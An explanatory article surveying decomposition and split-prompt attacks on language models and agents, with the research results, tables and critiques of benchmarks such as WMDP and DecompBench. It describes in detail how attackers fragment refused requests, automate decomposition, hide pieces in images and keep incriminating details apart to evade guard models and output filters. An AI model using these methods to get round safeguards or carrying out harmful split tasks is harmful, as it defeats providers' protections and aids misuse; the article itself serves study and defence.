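# Decomposition attacks: splitting a refused request into harmless-looking questions

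## What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack uses a language model to help with a task that the model refuses to do. Language models are the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker splits the task into smaller questions that look harmless, asks the model each one separately, and combines the answers. The questions need no trick wording, and the model may never write a sentence that its developer would object to.

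Attackers already seem to be using this method. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite a November 2025 espionage campaign whose operators split a cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them through Claude Code, a programming agent, over multiple interactions.

### How a model refuses, and what a guard model adds

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional method, which treats every request as either safe or unsafe and trains the model to comply fully with the safe ones and decline the rest. But the model ends up reacting to the intent that the wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for exactly the same technical information, one worded like an engineering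 exercise and the other sounding slightly more malicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training. Automatic graders score each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product h × s. A plainly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while general advice that omits the risky details can still score well. This method puts more emphasis on whether the answer is safe than on whether the question is, which helps when the user's intent is unclear. But the graders still score one response to one prompt. If that response is harmless by itself, s is 1, and the training pushes the model to be as helpful as it can.

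Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, so that the service can block the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are two examples. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that the papers introducing such guards report accuracy over single prompts and responses. It also points out that a service can't set the guard to block anything faintly suspicious, because it must keep the fraction of innocent traffic it blocks small.

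Some guards check more than one message, but usually only within a single conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic that judges each answer in the context of the conversation around it. Safety tests also tend to cover single messages or single conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, for example, gives results for single harmful requests and for multi-turn conversations.

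In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a defence "stateless" if it judges only the current request, and they hold that most language model services rely on such defences. That fairly describes the norm, though no longer every service. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists offline detection alongside trained refusals and classifiers, and reports working to make its safeguards handle context from several conversations.

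### The secret sauce, and three conditions

Suppose a restaurant runs an assistant on its website, and the owner has instructed it never to give out the recipe for the house sauce. A customer asks for the recipe, and the assistant politely refuses. He opens a new chat and asks which ingredients usually make a brown sauce taste smoky and sweet. In another chat he asks how much vinegar cooks generally use for a cup of sugar, and in a third he asks at what temperature sugar starts to burn. The assistant answers all three questions, which any cookery book would cover. The customer then combines the answers and cooks the sauce at home.

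This example has the same structure as the serious cases, although the ban comes from an owner's instruction rather than from safety training and nobody gets hurt. The assistant is the target model, and the small questions are the fragments. The customer is both the decomposer, who writes the fragments, and the composer, who combines the answers. In automated attacks, a second AI system usually does both jobs. The attacker runs this system himself, and it is called a weak model because it is less capable and has no working refusals.

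Three conditions define the attack:

1. The target model refuses the whole task when the attacker asks for it outright, in what researchers call a direct query.
2. The target model answers the fragments.
3. The combined answers accomplish the task.

Pramod and colleagues put part of this into notation, writing h for the harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ for the fragments. In a decomposition attack, the fragments together are enough for the goal, (q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ) ⊨ h, but no single fragment is, qᵢ ⊭ h for every i. The notation leaves out the refusal, and it relates the requests to the goal, although the attacker actually works with the answers.

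In practice, the listed conditions may be only partly met. For example, the target may answer only some of the fragments. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) attacked several models with hard biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the fragments but 3% of the original questions, and for GPT-5 the figures were 48.3% and about 1%. The composer therefore often has only about half of the answers, but the attack can still work.

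Those figures look low beside a result from Kothamasu and colleagues, who showed three guard models isolated fragments from their own benchmark and found that the guards labelled about 97% of them benign. But the tasks differ, and the target model may still refuse a fragment that a guard labels benign.

The word "accomplish" also needs a test, because a customer who has every figure he needs may still cook a bad copy of the dish. Sun and colleagues therefore count success in two ways. An attack succeeds "abstractly" once the attacker has received every required piece. It succeeds in the "realized" sense only if the pieces work and fit together into an output that passes a check of the whole task. In the restaurant example, the check is a taste test by someone who knows the original dish.

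### Two near misses

Now suppose the customer is a professional chef who could have worked out the recipe from one tasting. The assistant refuses to give him the recipe but answers his small questions, and the sauce comes out right. All three conditions hold, even though the assistant gave him nothing he needed. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) describe an absurd extreme, in which an attacker who can already write the harmful text has a model copy it and calls that misuse. They argue that combining models benefits an attacker only if he is limited in some way. Either he wants the work automated and has to fix his strategy in advance, or the task is beyond what a human can do alone.

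Benchmark designers deal with this by adding a requirement. Kothamasu and colleagues admit only tasks that a weak model can't complete by itself, to rule out what they call the "degenerate case" where no decomposition is needed. Brown and colleagues and Sun and colleagues have similar rules. Such a requirement is sensible for choosing test tasks but is better kept out of the definition, because someone can carry out a decomposition attack without getting anything he couldn't have had otherwise. Misuse uplift measures that gain separately, as the attacker's success with the target model minus his success without it.

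The other near miss is a restaurant assistant that prints the recipe for anyone who asks. Splitting the question into ten parts is not a decomposition attack here, because the assistant would not have refused the original question.

Some experiments have split questions that the model would have answered anyway. A common source of test questions is WMDP, a multiple-choice set meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. When Brown and colleagues put its questions directly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, the models answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. An experiment that splits such questions may show that the attacker collected useful information, but it can't show that the attack got past a refusal.

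In response, Brown and colleagues built a harder set, keeping only questions that the Claude models refused, but refusal still depended on the target. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.7% of the biology questions right when asked directly and 82.0% under a standard decomposition attack. The attack added only 4.3 percentage points, so the 82.0% alone would make it seem far more effective than it was. Evaluators have to check refusal separately for each target by running the direct query.

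### Jailbreaks and gradual escalation

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model produce an output that its developer trained it to refuse. In the restaurant example, the customer might claim to be the new head chef, and the assistant might then print the recipe. A filter that compares the assistant's answers with the recipe could catch this, whatever story the customer told. In a decomposition attack, the assistant never prints the recipe, so the same filter would not detect the attack.

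Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turn this into two kinds of adversary with two ways of keeping score. The jailbreaker is a "security adversary", who scores 1 if the model's output belongs to a set of prohibited outputs and 0 if it doesn't. The decomposition attacker is an "inferential adversary". He wants to know something, and his score is how far the answers moved him towards it. If p is the probability he gave the correct answer before the attack and p′ the probability he gives it afterwards, the leakage is

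p′ × log(p′ / p).

A customer can become more confident that the secret ingredient is tamarind without the assistant ever confirming it. If his confidence goes from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2.0. If it goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, it has also grown ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because he still doesn't believe it. The factor p′ in front keeps the leakage from such useless gains small.

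In a gradual escalation jailbreak, the user starts with an innocent request and goes a little further with each message until the model produces what it would have refused at the start. Glukhov and colleagues stress that this too ends in a prohibited output, which an output filter could block. Split-prompt attacks, where the target model reassembles the pieces of a harmful request and answers it, also end in a prohibited output.

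An attack therefore counts as decomposition or escalation depending on whether any single output is prohibited, not on the number of conversations. An attacker can send all his fragments in a single chat. Half of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues consists of such decomposition attacks, and the other half covers a different kind of attack. In each decomposition case, the attacker sends three to thirteen requests, typically seven, to an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as email.

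By that standard, some of the research examples are borderline. In Pramod and colleagues' example, the agent sends a phishing email long before it reaches the final goal, and most providers would forbid that step on its own. A guard therefore has a fair chance of catching such an attack partway through. Kothamasu and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires every fragment to be harmless in isolation.

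### Where the idea came from

The argument dates from July 2023, when Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described "Mosaic Prompts" in *LLM Censorship*. They started from compositionality, the idea that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. A forbidden text is then w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are the parts and S is the structure that joins them. Each part can be permissible on its own. If the user requests each part in a fresh conversation, a filter has access to only one part at a time, and never to S. However accurate the filter is on single texts, it can't catch w, because the user assembles w elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform an act that seems innocent to them and together poison a human.

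The 2023 paper acknowledges that its argument becomes absurd at the extreme, because every text breaks down into letters and no filter could ban those. Letters are useless to someone who doesn't already know the text, so the attack needs a user who knows the structure S and which permissible parts to ask for. This is a serious restriction, since the customer who asks about smoke, vinegar and burning sugar has already guessed a good deal about the sauce. The paper argued from principle and illustrations, and did not measure how often a real attacker could meet this requirement.

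Two papers in the summer of 2024 described ways to automate the attack. In June, Jones and colleagues had a weak model propose harmless tasks related to the forbidden one and passed them to a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model then used the solutions to complete the forbidden task. Unlike in the 2023 scheme, not every part had to be permissible, because the weak model could do the malicious but easy ones itself. In July, Glukhov, Han and their co-authors also automated the questioning and introduced the name "decomposition attacks".

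They also saw a precedent in data privacy. Organisations once published records with the names removed, assuming this made people anonymous, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details.

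## How the attack works when the questions are asked separately

In the automated attack that Glukhov and colleagues described in July 2024, a small model does the work that the customer with the sauce did by hand, and the later questions depend on the first answers. Suppose the customer runs such a model on his laptop and allows it two rounds of three questions each.

1. The model reads the original request, "How does this restaurant make its house sauce?", and writes three smaller questions. One of them asks what makes a brown sauce taste smoky and sweet.
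2. Each question goes to the restaurant's assistant in a new chat. If the restaurant has a filter on questions or answers and the filter blocks one, the model gets an empty reply.
3. The assistant answers at length, with advice on storage and serving. The model picks out the part that bears on the house sauce and adds it, with the question, to a running list that the paper calls a "knowledge pile".
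4. The model reads the list and writes three new questions. If it has learned that cooks usually get the smoke from chipotle peppers and the sweetness from molasses, it can now ask how much molasses balances one chipotle.
5. After the last round, the model reads the original request together with the whole list and writes out a recipe.

The small model acts as decomposer, extractor and composer. Its instructions include a few examples of each job, and it needs no extra training. The target model only answers questions and never receives the original request or the list.

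Each question arrives in an empty chat, so it has to make sense by itself. An assistant can't answer "How much of the second ingredient?" if it hasn't been told what the ingredients are. Glukhov and colleagues report that their attacker models often made this mistake. Given a question about a computer program, one model asked for the values of the program's variables without including the program, and the target replied that it couldn't see any code. Other questions, such as "At what temperature does sugar burn?", can't be split into useful smaller ones. In a similar case, the attacker model repeated the original question.

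Brown and colleagues used a simpler version with a single round, in which the decomposer writes all the fragments before the target answers any of them. The customer's model would have to send questions about chipotle, smoked paprika and liquid smoke all at once, before any answer could indicate which one matters, and it couldn't fix a bad question afterward. A single round is probably enough when the attacker can list the parts of the task beforehand. Extra rounds should help more when the next question depends on an earlier answer, but Glukhov and colleagues always ran two rounds, so their results don't show how much the second one added.

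### What an output filter can check

An output filter that never made a mistake would stop a jailbreaker completely, because in the formal version of the threat, the provider knows which outputs are prohibited.

The attacker who wants to infer something is harder to stop, because his success depends on what he already believed and what other answers he has collected, neither of which is in the output. A pastry chef learns nothing new from being told the temperature at which sugar burns, but the same fact may complete the recipe for a customer who has worked out everything else. An output filter checks only the assistant's reply, which is identical in both cases. If the restaurant made the filter stricter, it would block the answer for everyone who wants to make caramel.

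### Measuring the leak

The leakage score, p_after × log(p_after / p_before), was designed for this second attacker. To calculate it, Glukhov and colleagues give the attacker model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to the letter of the right answer. They do this before the attack (p_before) and again afterwards with the knowledge pile added to the prompt (p_after).

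They considered two simpler measures. The change in accuracy misses a rise in the model's confidence in the right answer from 40% to 95% if that answer was already its first choice. The logarithm of the ratio alone captures changes in confidence, but it gives a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same score as one from 0.1 to 0.9, so the formula also multiplies by the final belief.

Suppose an attacker has no idea which of a question's four options is right, so p_before is 0.25. After the attack, he gives the right answer a probability of 0.70. The ratio is 2.8, its natural logarithm is about 1.03, and the leakage is 0.70 × 1.03 = 0.72. Complete certainty in the right answer would have scored 1.39. But if he had started nearly sure of a wrong option, with only 0.01 on the right one, the same final belief of 0.70 would score 2.97. An average over many questions therefore depends heavily on the ones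 where the attacker was initially confident in a wrong answer.

The score doesn't penalize attacks that mislead the attacker. If the answers lower his probability for the correct answer from 0.25 to almost 0, the leakage is almost zero, just as if he had learned nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept this because a provider has no reason to worry about an attacker who is sure of something false. That makes sense for a provider, but it also means that the attacker can't tell from a high average whether to trust any particular result.

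The paper uses this score to define what a defence against inference must achieve. The provider sets a limit ε on how much any single answer may leak on average. Over k questions, the total leakage is then at most kε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. One way to enforce the limit is to withhold answers at random. If an answer could leak 0.72 at worst and the limit is 0.12, the assistant may reply only one time in six, even to honest users with the same question. The paper proves more generally that any defence that limits leakage also limits what an honest user can learn when his question overlaps with the attacker's.

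### The 2024 experiment

The test questions came from WMDP. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about knowledge that leads up to something dangerous, borders on it or forms a component of it, and removed sensitive material (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). *The WMDP Benchmark* also warns that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may still be unable to combine the knowledge into the steps needed to create a weapon. Likewise, an attacker who gets a WMDP question right has obtained one piece of background knowledge and may still be unable to create a weapon.

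Glukhov and colleagues kept only the questions that Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, labelled unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The target was Llama-3.1-70B. Llama Guard 3 screened its inputs and outputs, and a smaller filter looked for jailbreaks. The attacker model was either Mistral-7B, which had no safety training, or Llama-3.1-8B, which had some. The researchers skipped questions on which the attacker model was already almost certain of one option, and ran the attack five times on each of the rest.

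The comparison attack was an adapted version of PAIR, a jailbreak in which the attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and keeps rewriting the prompt until it judges that the target has answered. Both attacks were limited to a small number of messages, typically six for decomposition. The table gives the mean leakage with its standard error, and the average number of times the filters flagged something per attack.

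| Attacker model and subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | p-value of the difference | Flags per attack, decomposition | Flags per attack, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
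| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more on average in all four comparisons and set off fewer flags. However, the difference in leakage for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. The largest difference, for Mistral in biology, is also uncertain. Running four tests calls for stronger evidence from each, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which only the two Llama results meet. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so these means are better compared with each other than with the 0.72 worked out above, which would be 1.04 in base 2.

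The flag counts matter if a provider bans users who trigger its filters too often. With Llama as the attacker model, a biology attack set off 0.03 flags on average, or about one flag for every 33 attacks. A provider that waited for a second or third flag before acting would almost never catch this attacker.

Glukhov and his co-authors speculate that PAIR did worse because its prompt must both get past the filters and draw a clear answer to a question that the filters would block. Decomposition can get something useful from every reply. PAIR was also designed to extract prohibited outputs, which a score for inference doesn't measure.

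Sometimes PAIR worked by inference anyway. In one run printed in the later version of Glukhov and colleagues' paper, it turned a question with a harmful aim into a research proposal with the opposite, beneficial aim. Although PAIR is a jailbreak method, the target produced nothing the filters would flag as prohibited, so they let the exchange through. The attacker model ended up assigning the right option a probability of 80%. The two kinds of adversary therefore have different goals but can use the same prompt.

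That later version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, with a larger experiment in place of the first one. It added computer security questions, a second guard model called ShieldGemma, a third attacker model and three more targets. Decomposition again extracted more information than PAIR on average and triggered fewer flags. It was also faster, because it often needed fewer than six questions.

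One of the new targets was a version of Llama-3.1-70B that had undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its score on WMDP biology fell from 82% to 44%, where guessing gives 25%, but the decomposition attack remained effective against it. Perhaps the fragments drew on ordinary textbook knowledge, which unlearning is supposed to leave intact. Some of the gain may also have come from the attacker model itself. The "before" probability is the attacker model's immediate guess, whereas the "after" probability comes once it has broken the question down, and models often do better when they work in steps. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the attacker model answer its own fragments, but the paper has no such control.

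### Did the questions need splitting?

Brown and colleagues object that earlier work, including this experiment, tested decomposition on tasks that "frontier models answer without refusal or that require manual checks". An attacker has no reason to split WMDP questions if the model answers them directly, as the Claude models did, and splitting them could even make the attack less effective. When Brown and colleagues tried decomposition on WMDP questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly, it did worse than simply asking.

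Filtering the dataset partly addresses this. The 2024 experiment used only questions that the guard would have blocked if someone had sent them directly, so the attack did get past a real barrier.

But a guard model decided which questions were blocked, and different guard models block different questions. The full WMDP dataset has 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*). Llama Guard alone had flagged under 3% of the biology questions and about 16% of the chemistry questions. For the ICLR version, Glukhov and colleagues kept a question if either Llama Guard or ShieldGemma flagged it, which raised the number of chemistry questions from 64 to 283, almost 70% of the total. The same paper says that domain experts did not consider the WMDP questions and answers explicitly dangerous. In this experiment, the "impermissible"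 in "impermissible information leakage" therefore means that a guard model flagged the question.

The questions were selected using the guard's label, so the target, Llama-3.1-70B, might have answered some of them if the guard had let them through. For those questions, the attack got past the guard but didn't have to get past the model's safety training. A provider that runs both would want to know which one failed.

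The target's 82% on WMDP biology doesn't settle whether it would refuse the same questions in open form, because the multiple-choice format changes how models behave. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions both with and without the answer options. Llama refused some of the open questions in more than half of ten attempts. When those questions came with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, it almost never refused, and it got them right about as often as the questions it had already been willing to answer. The researchers trace the effect to the instruction to reply with a letter.

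This weakens the objection somewhat. A model that picks the right letter for nearly every WMDP question might still refuse many of them in the open form a real attacker would use. Still, the result comes from two small models, and the format doesn't always have this effect. Brown and colleagues also used multiple choice for their harder questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 refused more than 90% of those. To settle the question for the 2024 experiment, someone would have to ask Llama-3.1-70B the flagged questions in open form, with the guards switched off, and count the refusals.

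Multiple choice also makes the attacker's job easier. According to the 2023 paper on mosaic prompts, an attacker must already know which parts to ask for, and the four options supply much of that knowledge. In one successful run in the ICLR paper, the attacker model initially put 84% on a wrong option and 10% on the right one. It then asked one question about each of three options and finished with 98.5% on the right answer. The restaurant equivalent would be a note on the menu saying that the secret ingredient is tamarind, molasses, coffee or soy sauce, so that the customer would only have to ask what each does to a sauce. Open tasks, such as those that Kothamasu and colleagues give to agents, have no such list, so the decomposer has to come up with the possibilities itself.

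## When the target model or its workspace puts the pieces back together

In the attacks described so far, the attacker combines the answers himself. In others, the target model combines them for him, or the pieces come together in files and services that an agent works on. Where this happens determines which safeguards could stop the attack.

If the restaurant customer combines the answers at home, the attack can work without any safeguard malfunctioning, because each question is harmless by itself and nobody compares the questions with each other.

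Suppose he instead cuts the forbidden question into pieces, sends them all in one chat, and tells the assistant to join them and answer. This is a split-prompt attack, and it works only if three things happen. A filter on incoming messages has to miss the question because it is in pieces. The assistant has to work out the question and answer it rather than refuse. Any filter on outgoing messages has to let the recipe through, even though the recipe is what the owner banned.

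In the third case, the assistant is an agent with access to the restaurant's files. An employee who isn't allowed to see the recipe asks it to list last month's ingredient deliveries in a spreadsheet. In a new session, he asks it to divide the quantities by the number of bottles filled. In another, he asks it to move the spreadsheet to a folder he can open. The spreadsheet is now more or less the recipe, though the agent never wrote one in any message. The employee succeeds if the agent accepts each step and nobody checks the final files.

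### Payload splitting, DrAttack and Jigsaw Puzzles

Split-prompt attacks are older than the automated attacks in which the attacker combines the answers. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where attackers break a malicious program into parts that a scanner doesn't recognise. They noticed that a language model can follow instructions much as a computer runs a program, for example by storing bits of text under names and joining them later, so an attacker can send a request in pieces and have the model assemble it.

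They called this "payload splitting". *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) lists two other names, "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation attack", and traces the second to 2022. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) uses "payload splitting" more broadly, to include any jailbreak that spreads the harm over several messages.

Kang and colleagues tried 25 scenarios on OpenAI's service, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. Thirteen went through without any attack, and OpenAI's defences blocked the other 12. Payload splitting then got 11 of those 12 (92%) past the input filter, the output filter and the model's own refusals. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI blocked many of their prompts, but modified versions still worked.

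*DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) automated the splitting. The program uses a request's grammar to cut it into phrases, then adds a harmless example from which the target model can infer how the phrases fit together. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, human raters counted 80% of the attacks on GPT-4 as successful, compared with 15% for the best earlier method tested. The rate was also 80% for Gemini Pro, but 26% for Claude 2.

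These rates depend a good deal on who judges the answers. When a GPT model judged them instead of people, the rate for GPT-4 was 63%. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the disclaimers that some models add to harmful answers, which can mislead an automated judge. That may be right for GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain why human raters counted fewer successes than the automated judge for the smaller Llama 2 model (37% against 50%).

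They also tested whether splitting was needed to disguise the request or whether changing the words was enough. Replacing words with synonyms, without splitting, worked on GPT-3.5 only 3.1% of the time and never on Llama 2. Success on GPT-3.5 also depended on the kind of harmless example placed around the pieces, ranging from 43% to 75%.

In *Jigsaw Puzzles*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) split the sensitive words themselves, so some of the pieces mean nothing. They sent each piece as a separate message in one conversation, then told the model to answer the joined question. They report an average success rate of 93.76% on 189 harmful questions and five models, counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. About 77% of single attempts succeeded.

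Yang and colleagues' prompt also contains instructions that weaken the model's safeguards whether or not the question is split. They tested these instructions with the question left whole, so their results show what splitting added. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Target model | Direct query | Instructions, whole question | Instructions, split question | Added by splitting (points) |
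|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.0 | 61.6 | 86.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.6 | 27.7 | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 6.6 | 66.8 | 60.3 |

On GPT-4, the instructions accounted for nearly all of the very high success rate, so that result is hardly evidence about splitting. GPT-4o is a much better example, because the same instructions failed when the question was whole but worked on two attempts out of three when it was split.

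### Can an output filter stop these attacks?

An output filter should have a chance against these attacks, because each one ends with the target model writing the prohibited answer in one piece, but the filters of the time did poorly. Payload splitting got past OpenAI's output filter in 2023. When Li and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to screen the answers, about 75% of their attacks still succeeded. PAIR, the jailbreak that Glukhov and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't split anything, yet about 74% of its attacks succeeded in the same test, so the filter was probably just weak.

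The results from Yang and colleagues are more encouraging for defenders. They counted an attempt as successful if Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer harmful, so a provider that ran the same guard model on its outgoing answers might have blocked most of the successes in the table. It might have missed some, because the researchers had the guard judge each answer as a reply to the original question, while a filter on a live service would have that question only in pieces. Among the five models, the full attack had the lowest success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose service checked outputs as well as inputs.

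An output filter would miss one attack related to payload splitting. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes job applicants who scatter parts of an instruction through a CV. A screening assistant joins the parts when it summarises the document and then recommends the applicant. The attacker wants a favourable recommendation, which is a normal output rather than a prohibited answer, so the assistant has no request to refuse.

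### Why a model may not recognise the question it has put together

It seems odd that the model doesn't refuse the joined question, since it must in some sense have understood the question to give a useful answer.

The attack probably works partly because refusal depends on wording, as it did for OpenAI's o3. A question split into pieces looks little like the questions models are trained to refuse. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models whose internal probabilities researchers can read. Both were much less likely to begin a refusal when the harmful request arrived in fragments. The researchers describe this as reduced attention to the harmful words, but their experiment measured the chance of a refusal, not attention.

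Timing may also matter. A model writes its answer one word at a time, and if it refuses, it usually does so in the first few words. If it joins the pieces only while answering, the complete question never appears in the prompt, and its meaning becomes clear only after the answer has begun.

GPT-4o behaved as this explanation predicts. It refused far more often when Yang and colleagues let it write out the joined question before answering. Attempts also succeeded less often when all the pieces arrived in a single message, 10.9% of the time instead of 66.8%.

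The pattern was less clear in the other models. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B gave about the same results whether or not they were allowed to write out the question, perhaps because they rarely wrote it out anyway. For GPT-4o-mini, writing it out slightly helped the attacker. That model sometimes failed to put the pieces together and answered some other question, so its safety came partly from being less capable. A split-prompt attack needs a target that can reassemble the question but doesn't then refuse to answer it.

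If the timing explanation is right, models that reason in writing before they answer should be harder to attack this way, because the joined question would often appear in their reasoning. The tests from 2023 and 2024 included no such models. In a separate test on 50 questions, Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4 in advance that it still knows right from wrong when a question is split into pieces. The warning helped only a little, reducing the share of questions they could get answered within 15 attempts from 92% to 76%.

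### One, two or three sub-questions

In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (February 2026) varied the number of pieces and attacked newer targets, vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A small language model splits the harmful request into three sub-questions. The attacker turns each one into a picture of text, places them among nine other pictures containing trivia questions, and asks the target to address the three together. The target still combines the pieces, but they are now questions rather than fragments of a sentence.

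The attack succeeded on 44% of 750 harmful requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64% against GPT-4.1 mini, both released in 2025. Success rates for three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL fell in between. These are small or mid-range models, so the strongest models of 2026 may respond differently.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of sub-questions on the Qwen models.

| Target model | Whole request | Two sub-questions | Three sub-questions |
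|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1% | 38.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.1% | 38.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 22.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% |

They write that the whole request "consistently fails", which is a little strong given that it succeeded 22% of the time, but splitting it clearly made a large difference. Three sub-questions worked best on every model. They state that using more than three brought no further gain and made the splitting slower, but give no figures for this. On the largest model, even the third sub-question added only three points.

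The attack needed both the splitting and the pictures. When the researchers sent the same sub-questions as ordinary text, success fell to between 12% and 20%, about the same as when they put the whole request in a picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training is weaker for text that a model reads from an image.

They also believe that the trivia questions distract the model and keep it from connecting the pieces. The results for the two smaller Qwen models fit that account, since success dropped to around 30% without the trivia. But on the largest model, removing the trivia only lowered the success rate from 57.6% to 56.5%, so the attack evidently didn't depend on distraction there.

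OpenAI's moderation tool, used as an input filter, flagged none of these attacks on the Qwen models, and the best specialised guard model flagged about 15%. All the filters in this test checked only the input. The researchers counted successes with a classifier that examined the output, where the harmful material had been put back together.

### When the pieces meet in a workspace

An agent can do harm without writing anything that a filter would block. To measure this, Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, cloud storage and a chat system. Almost half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

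The researchers designed the tasks so that an attacker could split them. They first wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. Each outline is a graph that shows the steps and which steps depend on the results of others. A program then filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as reading a database table or uploading a file. GPT-4o turned each completed graph into a request that describes only the goal, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

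Even a routine action, such as inserting a row into a table, can look harmful if the instruction says that the row is backdated and the table is the audit log. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o again, this time as the decomposer. They gave it the harmful request and a description of the workspace, roughly what a real attacker would have, and required it to keep an action and its incriminating details in separate instructions. It produced 1,522 subtasks, about six per task.

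Three guard models labelled these subtasks benign about 97% of the time. On a random sample of 150 subtasks, one human annotator agreed with the guards between 95% and 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the typical subtask looks innocent, but an attacker needs a whole series of them to go through. If 3% of the subtasks look suspicious and no two of those belong to the same task, about 18% of the tasks contain one. A strict filter might therefore interrupt more than 3% of the attacks.

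Each agent received every task twice, once whole and once as a series of subtasks. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if a different user had sent the next one, so the agent could build on earlier subtasks only through what remained in the workspace. At the end, they compared the workspace with a list of checkpoints, such as whether a particular row was in the database. They scored about three quarters of the checkpoints with fixed rules alone and relied at least partly on GPT-4o for the rest.

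In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent passed all its checkpoints. The checkpoint columns show partial completion as the share of all checkpoints passed. A split task counts as refused if the agent explicitly declined any of its subtasks. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Checkpoints, whole | Checkpoints, split |
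|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 | 12.4 | 87.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 | 11.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 64.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 14.6 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 | 9.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 | 6.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 | 13.7 | 61.9 |

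Splitting removed most refusals from every agent. The three smaller agents at the top of the table, which the researchers ran three times each, had refusal rates between 1.84% and 6.19% after splitting. The researchers ran the other four once each, and the two newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused noticeably more often. Because Kothamasu and colleagues chose tasks that can be split, the figures apply to attackers who have found such a task.

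GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. Extra refusals can explain about half of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5-mini, but only a third of the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. After reading the agents' transcripts, the researchers attributed the lower completion rates to "overthinking". Suspicious agents may also sometimes skip a step without saying so. The researchers would have counted this as a lack of capability, because they counted only explicit refusals as refusals.

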